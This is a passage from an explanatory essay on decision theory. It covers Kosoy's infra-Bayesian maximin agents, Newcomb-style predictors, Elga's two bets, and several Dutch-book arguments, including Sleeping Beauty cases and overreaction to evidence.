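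Ingrid may be unsure which of these situations she is in. As Kosoy explains on AXRP, an infra-Bayesian can have a prior over several credal sets. It finds the worst case within each set, then averages these values using the prior. If Ingrid gives a probability of λ to the hypothesis that the predictor can foresee her coin, tossing it is worth

0.05(1 − λ) − 0.475λ = 0.05 − 0.525λ

She therefore tosses the coin if λ is below about 9.5 per cent, and otherwise abstains.

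The calculation is set up as a zero-sum game. The agent picks a policy, and an imagined opponent picks the member of the set that is worst for the agent. Kosoy has called this opponent Murphy, after Murphy's law, and describes it as a mathematical way of representing caution about uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The agent need not believe that anyone is actually working against it.

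On this reading, maximin also distinguishes between two policies that are equally good under an equilibrium prior, "always yes" and the fair coin. In the two-question game, "always yes" is worth −$0.475 under maximin and the coin is worth $0.05, so maximin selects the coin, which the predictor cannot exploit.

### Learning part of the truth

Ingrid knew the rules of her game from the start. An agent that has to learn the rules can treat each credal set as a property that its environment may have. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1. The odd-numbered bits may follow any rule, including one that no computer could carry out.

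Kosoy introduced such hypotheses, which she called incomplete models, in *Forecasting using incomplete models*. The paper proves that for any countable list of them, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true environment satisfies, and it may satisfy several. For example, if the second bit of every pair repeats the first, the forecaster learns to expect the repetition, even if an adversary reads each forecast before choosing the first bit.

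The proof assigns gamblers to each model who make money if the model is true and the forecasts keep violating it. Since the forecaster keeps every gambler's profit finite, the forecasts cannot violate a true model forever.

For an agent that acts, the aim is a guarantee about payoffs. If the environment has one of the properties in the agent's prior, the agent's average payoff should in the long run be at least the maximin value of that property. In the standard bet, the prior might include these three:

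| Property | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Anything may happen to a bet | Abstain | $0 |
| A private coin wins half the time | Toss the coin | $0.05 |
| In each round, yes has a probability of at least 0.6 | Bet yes | $0.26 |

Only the first property holds against a predictor that foresees everything, and the agent should learn to abstain. The second also holds if the predictor cannot foresee the coin. The agent can earn $0.26 a round against a careless bookmaker who asks too many questions whose answer is yes. The agent doesn't need to know how anyone selects the questions, so a prior without a grain of truth is less of a problem for it than for Bob.

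Whether an agent can actually learn this way depends on the class of properties. Kosoy and her co-authors study this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes the outcome. In their version, each arm has an unknown credal set, and an adversary may choose any distribution from it after seeing which arm the agent picked. Regret over T rounds is

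R_T = T × V* − (expected total reward)

where V* is the maximin value the agent could guarantee if it knew the true credal sets. This is a different benchmark from the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Kosoy acknowledges that it is a weaker one, but it allows the agent to learn in settings where the older methods don't apply.

In one of her examples, a city wants to set its traffic lights to reduce drivers' waiting time. The average number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown. The split between trips to the beach and trips to the cinema varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. Her algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T.

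*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a general theory of which classes an agent can learn with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. It extends the √T rate to a form of reinforcement learning where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

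Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner can efficiently achieve the √T rate, up to logarithmic factors. A simpler version of their method starts with a narrow guess about the average outcomes each arm can produce, so its worst-case estimates are optimistic. It plays the most promising arm for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, it widens the guess and chooses again. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that no learner can improve on √T in this setting, and that several small generalisations of it are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them probably doesn't exist.

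These bounds apply to Kosoy's original argument. The property "anything may happen to a bet" is true of every predictor, and its maximin value is $0. If an agent's regret on a class that includes this property grows only as √T, the predictor's total winnings grow no faster than √T. The predictor may still make money, but its average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

### Unlimited reward for a wrong guess

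Kosoy wants the agent to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, but maximin doesn't guarantee this. If the imagined opponent may put the million in that box or leave it out, taking only that box is worth $0 in the worst case and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes both.

Kosoy's solution is to let the opponent guess what the agent will do, and to pretend that the agent receives an unlimited reward whenever the guess is wrong.

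| | Guess: one box | Guess: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong guess would be the best outcome for the agent, so the opponent never chooses one. The agent therefore plans as if the prediction will match whatever choice it makes, and it takes one box. It doesn't need credences conditional on its own act, or a belief that its choice affects the contents of the box.

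A commenter objected that Newcomb's problem already has payoffs for wrong predictions, so Kosoy had formalised a different problem. Kosoy replied that an agent reasoning this way would learn to take one box in a repeated game, and that an observer would have to call its behaviour rational whatever it believed about events that never happen. If the predictor is perfect, the agent will never see evidence against the unlimited reward for wrong predictions. Kosoy suggests modelling a predictor that sometimes errs as a perfect predictor with random noise added to its output. The agent can then use the true payoffs for errors caused by the noise.

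On AXRP, she describes a later version that replaces the reward with an empty credal set. A wrong prediction then leads to a state in which no outcome is possible, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. The calculation is the same, but the later version represents a wrong prediction as a contradiction instead of a reward.

The device works only if the agent's behaviour might reveal a wrong guess. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only to an agent that would have paid the $100 after heads. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay, but Omega guesses that it will refuse. There is an even chance that the coin lands heads and the agent's payment shows the guess to be wrong, which is enough to make the expected reward unlimited. The worst case is therefore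 a correct guess, and paying is worth $499,950 on average.

The device fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where one box contains a million only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. The opponent can guess that the agent would take both and leave the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so its behaviour can't show that the guess was wrong, and even an agent that would have taken one box doesn't get the million. To avoid this, Kosoy requires that the outcome not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. She calls this condition pseudocausality.

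The standard bet doesn't need the device, because a correct prediction is already the worst case for an agent that bets. A correct prediction is also the worst case for an agent that accepts the Adversarial Offer, so an agent that allows for one keeps its dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this repair, which uses several probability distributions.

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian program on a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the other. The program took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent and both boxes when the accuracy was lower. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers told the program how accurate the predictor was and how its prediction depended on the program's policy. The evidential formula gives the same threshold.

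### The same bet from a harmless bookmaker

An agent that refuses a predictor's bets may also refuse good ones. If a bookmaker drew questions at random from a balanced list and offered the standard terms, Bob would gain $50 on average over 1,000 rounds. An agent that has no coin to flip and still allows for every way the bookmaker might select questions would abstain and gain nothing.

Aryal and colleagues measured a similar drawback in their slot-machine experiment. When 99 per cent of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the 1,000-unit loss in every run, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior suffered it in 1.5 per cent of runs. But the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret, relative to the best policy for the true world, was 39.6 units, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

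Appel and Kosoy give a partial reply. An agent with low regret on every model in its class will also exploit harmless environments, because its average reward must approach the highest maximin value among the true models. If "the answers are evenly divided however I bet" is in the class and is true of the bookmaker, the agent will learn to take his bets.

The reply fails if the class lacks such a model. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could choose new probabilities within these ranges every round. The agent always played the second machine because its worst case was better, and would have kept doing so however often the first paid out more. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour on the grounds that an adversary might have made the first machine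 look attractive to lure the agent. But if there is no adversary, the agent never discovers that its caution has no benefit.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks a perfectly rational agent must always have precise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on a proposition H, which someone offers one after the other:

| | H is true | H is false |
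|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

The agent knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and will learn nothing about H in between. An agent with a precise credence in H always accepts at least one of the bets, because A is favourable if that credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4. But if the agent's credences range from 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. An agent that judges each bet separately by this value refuses both and misses a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this.

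Some defenders of imprecise credences accept the refusals. Elga reports Levi's view that an agent need not evaluate two separate decisions with the same distribution. He also quotes the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds. Seidenfeld was unsure whether such a person was a coward, but sure that "cowards may be rational".

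Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also thinks, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga did not establish his case.

Refusing complementary bets is easier to defend if the agent has separate prices for buying and selling. With credences from 0.1 to 0.8, it would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and would sell the same ticket for $80 or more. At prices in between, it does neither. The classical Dutch book argument assumes that the agent buys and sells at the same price, so it gives this agent no reason to trade at those prices. This defends refusing each bet by itself, but it is less convincing when the agent knows that it could take both and gain $5.

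Maximin doesn't lead to that result if the agent thinks ahead. Elga concedes this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Seidenfeld had pressed the point on him, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had made it independently. If the agent has accepted bet A, refusing bet B has a worst case of −$5, while accepting B guarantees $5, so the agent knows in advance that it would accept B. If it refuses A, it will refuse B too and end up with nothing. It therefore compares $5 with $0 and accepts both bets.

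The two sides of the standard bet have the same structure, and anyone who could take both at full stakes would be guaranteed a gain of ten cents. But the rules allow the agent only one side, so Ingrid isn't turning down a certain gain when she abstains.

### Paying not to know

Elga adds that maximin can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, a result he traces to Seidenfeld. In a simple example, the standard bet is on whether a fair coin has landed heads. The bookmaker knows no more than the agent, so a bet on heads is worth $0.05. The agent's credences in an unrelated proposition H run from 0.1 to 0.8. Before the agent bets, a friend who knows how the coin landed and whether H is true offers to reveal whether the two "match", meaning heads and H true, or tails and H false.

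Let h be the probability of H under some member of the credal set. The probability of a match is 1/2 whatever h is, but the probability of heads given a match is h. If the friend reports a match, an agent that updates every member has credences in heads from 0.1 to 0.8, so it refuses to bet. If the friend reports a mismatch, the interval is 0.2 to 0.9, and the agent also refuses. Because it foresees that it will refuse either way, it would pay up to five cents to stop the friend from reporting.

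But the plan "bet on heads whatever my friend reports" is worth $0.05 under every member of the set. The agent approves of this plan beforehand, then abandons it after either report. On AXRP, Kosoy calls this way of updating dynamically inconsistent. One solution is to choose a complete policy at the start and follow it. The other is to update in a way that keeps track of how the policy would have done in the cases the evidence has ruled out.

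Aryal and colleagues implement the latter method. Each member of the set is a probability distribution with a scale factor and a constant. When the agent learns something, it keeps the part of the distribution that fits the evidence and adds the expected reward from the rest to the constant. It then rescales the results, which doesn't change the ranking of its options. After a report of a match, a bet on heads is worth, before rescaling,

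(1.05h − 0.5) + (0.55 − 1.05h) = 0.05

The first bracket is what the bet the agent is about to make contributes. The second is what the same plan would have contributed if the friend had reported a mismatch. If the agent abstained now, only the second bracket would remain, which falls to −$0.29 when h is 0.8. The agent therefore bets on heads, as it planned, and has no reason to silence its friend.

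This consistency has its own drawback, because the agent lets a case it knows did not happen affect its decision. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent hands over $100 after seeing the coin land heads, though it can no longer win the million. Kosoy counts this as a success because the policy of paying is worth far more than the policy of refusing. Someone who thinks an agent should care only about what can still happen will count it against the theory.

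### Why judge by the worst case?

A credal set protects the agent only if its decision rule allows it to refuse both bets, and some rules don't. Elga considers a "midpoint rule", which would treat credences from 0.1 to 0.8 as a single credence of 0.45. An agent using this rule never abstains in the standard bet, and the predictor can exploit it in the same way as Bob. Levi's rule permits only options that maximise expected utility under at least one member of the set. It would forbid abstaining, because under every member one of the two bets is worth at least $0.05.

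Minimax regret does allow this. It chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. If the answer may be anything, betting yes or betting no could fall $2.10 short, while abstaining could fall only $1.10 short, so the agent abstains. Letting a private coin choose the bet could fall short by only $1.05 on average, so the agent tosses one if it can.

Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin when the agent knows more. Suppose the agent's credences in yes run from 0.47 to 0.60 and it has no coin. Under maximin it abstains, because betting yes has a worst-case expected loss of $0.013. Under minimax regret it bets yes, because that could fall at most about $0.13 short of the best option, while abstaining could miss an expected gain of $0.26.

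Kosoy defends maximin mainly by appealing to the learning guarantee. She wants an agent that can exploit any true property of its environment that it can understand, and the maximin value is what such a property guarantees. She also argues that the framework can express other aims, including minimax regret and doing at least as well as some fixed policy, if the agent has suitable hypotheses. But she acknowledges a drawback, which is that a framework that can express almost any aim puts few constraints on how an agent should behave. Much therefore depends on the agent's initial hypotheses. If Ingrid's set had contained only a predictor that picks its questions at random, she would have bet under maximin and lost as much as Bob.

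## Does losing to a predictor show that an agent is irrational?

Losing money does not by itself show that someone chose badly. A sensible bet can lose, and a homeowner who insures a house that never burns down ends up poorer than one who didn't. Critics of Bayesian agents therefore need to show more than that a predictor can take the agents' money. It matters how certain the loss was and whether the predictor used information the agent could not have had.

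### How sure the loss is

The games described so far differ in this respect:

| Game | Loss in one round | Loss over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's game, with a perfect predictor and both kinds of question | $1, certain | Certain |
| Two-question game | $0.475 on average | Nearly certain |
| Adversarial Offer, with a seller who is right 75 per cent of the time | $0.25 on average | Nearly certain |
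| Adversarial Offer with the chance to cancel on Monday | $0.20, certain | Certain |

Oesterheld and Conitzer think a guaranteed loss is arguably more convincing than an expected one, because causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to calculate expectations. A causal decision theorist who buys a box can reply that, by their own calculation, they expected to gain at least $0.50.

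This reply is weaker when the offer is repeated. If the agent buys 100 boxes and the seller's errors are independent, it has about a 3 per cent chance of having made a profit. After 1,000 boxes, the chance is less than one in a hundred million. The causal agent accepts that these figures forecast its own results, but it ignores them when it chooses the next box.

A loss can also be "certain" in different senses. The drinker with incoherent credences lost $0.05 whether or not he finished his eggnogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the loss in a proper Dutch book does not depend on any fact that could have been otherwise, so it reveals a defect within the agent's own system of beliefs. The losses in Kosoy's game do depend on such facts, so her argument does not show that the agent's credences are inconsistent. The Monday payment is closer to a proper Dutch book, because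 the agent ends up $0.20 poorer whatever the boxes contain. But an agent with the same beliefs about the seller would keep its money if it used the evidential formula on both days, so the fault, if there is one, lies in the decision rule.

A certain loss can be reasonable if it prevents a larger one, as the Monday payment does. A causal decision theorist might therefore doubt that Dutch books prove much. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Dutch-book arguments are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility. They think it would be odd to accept them for that purpose but dismiss them when they count against causal decision theory.

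### What the bookmaker may know

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed that a Dutch book counts against an agent only if the bookmaker doesn't need information that the agent lacks. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes the example Hitchcock used to make this point.

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. After heads she wakes on Monday only. After tails she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she cannot remember Monday. Suppose her credence in heads is 1/3 whenever she wakes, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. On Sunday, a bookmaker charges her $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. On Monday, he charges her $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails. Each price matches her credence at the time, but she pays $35 in total and collects $30 however the coin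 lands.

The bookmaker needs to know that it is Monday, which Beauty does not know. If he sold the second ticket every time she woke, she would buy it twice after tails and finish $5 ahead. If she knew that he sold it only on Mondays, she could work out the day from his offer. Her credence in tails would then fall to 1/2, and she would refuse to pay $20 for a ticket worth $15.

Conitzer applies the condition to the whole process by which the agent receives offers, because keeping only the bookmaker ignorant of the day would not prevent the loss. The bookmaker could try to offer the ticket at every waking while an assistant who knew the day stopped him on Tuesday, and Beauty would still lose.

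The repaired version of the Adversarial Offer, in which a third party makes the prediction and fills the boxes, seems to satisfy even this stricter condition. The seller offers the same two boxes at the same price whatever the prediction was, so the buyer learns nothing from the offer.

The same repair doesn't work for Kosoy's argument. A third party that chose the question would have to look at the answers, so it would play the same role as the assistant who controls what Beauty hears. Kosoy's game therefore fails Hitchcock's condition for a fair Dutch book.

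However, the reason for the condition applies less well to Kosoy's game. Beauty can protect herself by asking why she has received an offer, but asking this does not protect Kosoy's agent if it uses the causal formula.

The game can also be rebuilt to meet the condition. Suppose a third party predicts the agent's bet, puts a marble in a box if it expects the agent to bet that the box is empty, and otherwise leaves the box empty. In every round, a bookmaker who hasn't looked inside asks whether the box contains a marble and offers the standard terms. The question never changes, so the agent learns nothing from it. By the causal formula, one side of the bet is always worth at least $0.05. If the predictions are perfect, the agent loses every round.

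This version needs a more powerful opponent than Kosoy's predictor, which only has to find a suitable question. The third party has to arrange the answer, which it can do for a question about marbles but not for one about the capital of Australia.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also disputes the condition itself. If a Dutch book is meant to expose an inconsistency, the bookmaker's knowledge is irrelevant, because the consistency of an agent's beliefs doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Losing to a bookmaker who meets the condition doesn't prove that the agent is irrational either. In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, a man has taken a drug that in an hour will make him believe he can fly but will otherwise leave his mind clear. He might now sell, for $0.01, a ticket that pays $1 if he can fly, and buy it back in an hour for $0.90. A bookmaker who knows no more than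 he does makes $0.89. But the man would be foolish to start believing now that he can fly just because he will believe it later.

### Ignorance of logic

Some classical Dutch books also depend on what the bookmaker knows. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) imagines a first-year student who is about to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". The formula is true in all four rows of its truth table, but the student has not filled them in yet.

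Suppose the student's credence in the law is 0.8. A bookmaker who knows the law is a logical truth buys from the student, for $0.80, a ticket that pays $1 if the law holds. The student loses $0.20 in every logically possible case, so this is a Dutch book in the classical sense. Yet the student is surely not irrational to have some doubt before doing the exercise.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that an agent doesn't can make a Dutch book against that agent. To be safe, an agent would have to know every logical truth. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, considers this very unrealistic even for rational scientists. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it. If scientists can gain confidence in a theory by discovering that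 it explains an old observation, they cannot have known all the logical relations beforehand. Ian Hacking, who discussed the problem in 1967, and Eells both called for a weaker ban on Dutch books, and logical induction is one attempt to provide it.

Pettigrew develops Hacking's own proposal. Under this proposal, choosing an option is irrational if some alternative is better in every "personally possible" world, meaning every world the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or other means. Until the student finishes the truth table, Peirce's law fails in some personally possible world, and selling the ticket there earns $0.80. Once the student completes the fourth row, selling at that price is irrational. Pettigrew keeps the stricter standard for ideal agents with unlimited memory and computing power.

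By Hacking's test, most losses to a predictor are not signs of irrationality. The agent that used Laplace's rule thought it might win each of its six bets, and the buyer in the Adversarial Offer has a real chance of winning $2. Paying to cancel on Monday fails the test if we judge both days together, because refusing both offers is $0.20 better in every world. But passing the test is a weak defence. Someone who stakes their house on a single lottery ticket also passes, because they might win.

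An agent can also be exploitable because it doesn't know a logical fact. A predictor that runs a deterministic program's code learns what the program will choose, which is a logical fact that the program itself may not know until it has chosen. Kosoy's agent is like the student in this respect.

### Problems that punish a decision rule

Defenders can also object that the game is rigged against the agent's way of deciding. A benefactor might give $1 million to everyone who uses the evidential formula and nothing to anyone else. Causal agents would then do worse whatever they chose. As Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge, one can invent a problem like this against any decision theory, so no theory can earn the most in every situation.

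They reply that their buyer could keep its dollar but chooses not to. Rewarding the users of a rival theory does not alone lead anyone to give up money voluntarily. Newcomb's problem doesn't either, because a causal agent that foresees an empty opaque box will not pay more than $1,000 to play. The reply also applies to Kosoy's agent, which can abstain in every round.

This answers the charge of unfairness, but it would favour evidential agents only if they never voluntarily lost money themselves. A fine on everyone who used the evidential formula would not be a counterexample, because they would have to pay it whatever they chose. But Conitzer found a case in which evidential agents accept a guaranteed loss that they could have avoided.

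In this case, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she again remembers nothing of Monday. One fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

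| Second coin | Gain from the first ticket | Gain from tickets bought on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| Opposite | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |

Causal and evidential agents both buy the first ticket, which is worth $21 on average, but they differ when they wake. An agent can end up in a white room in three equally likely ways, two of which require the second coin to have landed on "opposite". A causal agent in a white room therefore values the new ticket at 2/3 × $33 = $22 and refuses to pay $24.

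An evidential agent treats buying in a white room as evidence that it also buys in a black one, since the colour gives it no reason to choose differently. If the coin landed on "opposite", it expects to make $9 twice. Its expected gain is

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

so it buys the ticket. By the same reasoning, it buys in a black room too, and it loses $2 overall however the coins land.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. A purchase in a black room loses money if the other room is grey, but an agent in a white room has already ruled out that case, so it counts purchases in black rooms only when they win. A policy of always buying the second kind of ticket loses $3 on average when judged before the experiment.

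This Dutch book satisfies Hitchcock's condition, because the bookmaker only needs to see the colour of the room. He could go to sleep and lose his memory along with Beauty. Memory loss is not essential, because two people who reason alike and share a bank account could lose money to the same scheme if one were assigned to white rooms, the other to black ones, and they could not communicate.

An evidential agent could escape by denying that its choice in a white room is evidence about its choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unappealing, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right.

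The scheme does not seem to work when the agent's choice is evidence only about something in its environment, such as a predictor's decision. An evidential agent might therefore apply its theory only in such cases, though Conitzer is unsure whether it could do so coherently. Refusing is still the better choice in the Adversarial Offer, but an agent that refuses can be led into a voluntary loss elsewhere.

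### When being predictable is harmless

A bookmaker can also exploit an agent without knowing more than the agent does about what they are betting on. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies a bookmaker and an agent who start with the same prior about an unknown state of the world. The agent sees a signal and updates its credences, perhaps incorrectly. The bookmaker knows how the agent updates but sees neither the signal nor the state. He then offers a menu of bets, from which the agent may take one or none.

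Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and the signal is right 75 per cent of the time. A Bayesian's credence in yes moves to 0.75 after a "yes" signal and to 0.25 after a "no" signal. An agent that overreacts might move to 0.9 or 0.1, and one that underreacts might move to 0.6 or 0.4.

The bookmaker can exploit the overreacting agent by offering a bet in which the agent wins $1 if the answer is yes and loses $4 if it is no. After a "yes" signal, the agent values the bet at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $4 = $0.50 and accepts, though the bet's true expected value is −$0.25. After a "no" signal it refuses, so its average loss per offer is $0.125. The bookmaker can multiply the stakes by any positive number without changing the agent's choices, so the expected loss has no limit.

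The underreacting agent refuses this bet. It can still make mistakes, but they don't cost it money on average. Suppose a bet wins $2 if the answer is yes and loses $1 if it is no. After a "no" signal, the agent values the bet at $0.20 and accepts, though its true value is −$0.25. But the agent also accepts the bet after a "yes" signal, when it is worth $1.25, so the average gain is $0.50.

von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that no menu can make an underreacting agent lose on average. With a single bet, the reason is that the agent's credence stays between the prior and the Bayesian value. If it wrongly accepts a bet after one signal, the bet must have been favourable under the prior, so its gains after other signals outweigh the loss. They suggest that this safety may explain why people in simple experiments usually underreact to evidence.

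A Bayesian is on the boundary between the two kinds of agent. The bookmaker can predict exactly what it will do after each signal, but he cannot exploit it, because whatever the signal, it accepts only bets with a non-negative expected value. The bookmaker has no information about the state, so his choice of menu cannot make those bets worse than they seem. Even if he saw the signal, he would only come to share the Bayesian's credences.

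Bayesian updating is safe here because the agent has taken into account any correlation between the offer and the state. Kosoy's predictor creates a correlation that the agent has missed by looking at the answers before it chooses a question, and the seller in the Adversarial Offer creates one by filling the boxes based on her prediction. A predictor that can do neither gains nothing from foreseeing the agent's bets.

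The shared prior matters too. Suppose the agent updates correctly but starts with a credence of 0.6 in yes, when the right prior is 0.5. After a "yes" signal, its credence rises to about 0.82 instead of 0.75, so it accepts the bet that wins $1 or loses $4. Its average loss is $0.125, the same as the overreacting agent's, and the bookmaker can again raise the stakes without limit. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that with two states and two signals, an agent with the wrong prior always overreacts to one of the signals. Conditionalization therefore does not protect an agent with the wrong prior, even from a bookmaker whose only knowledge about the answer is the correct prior.
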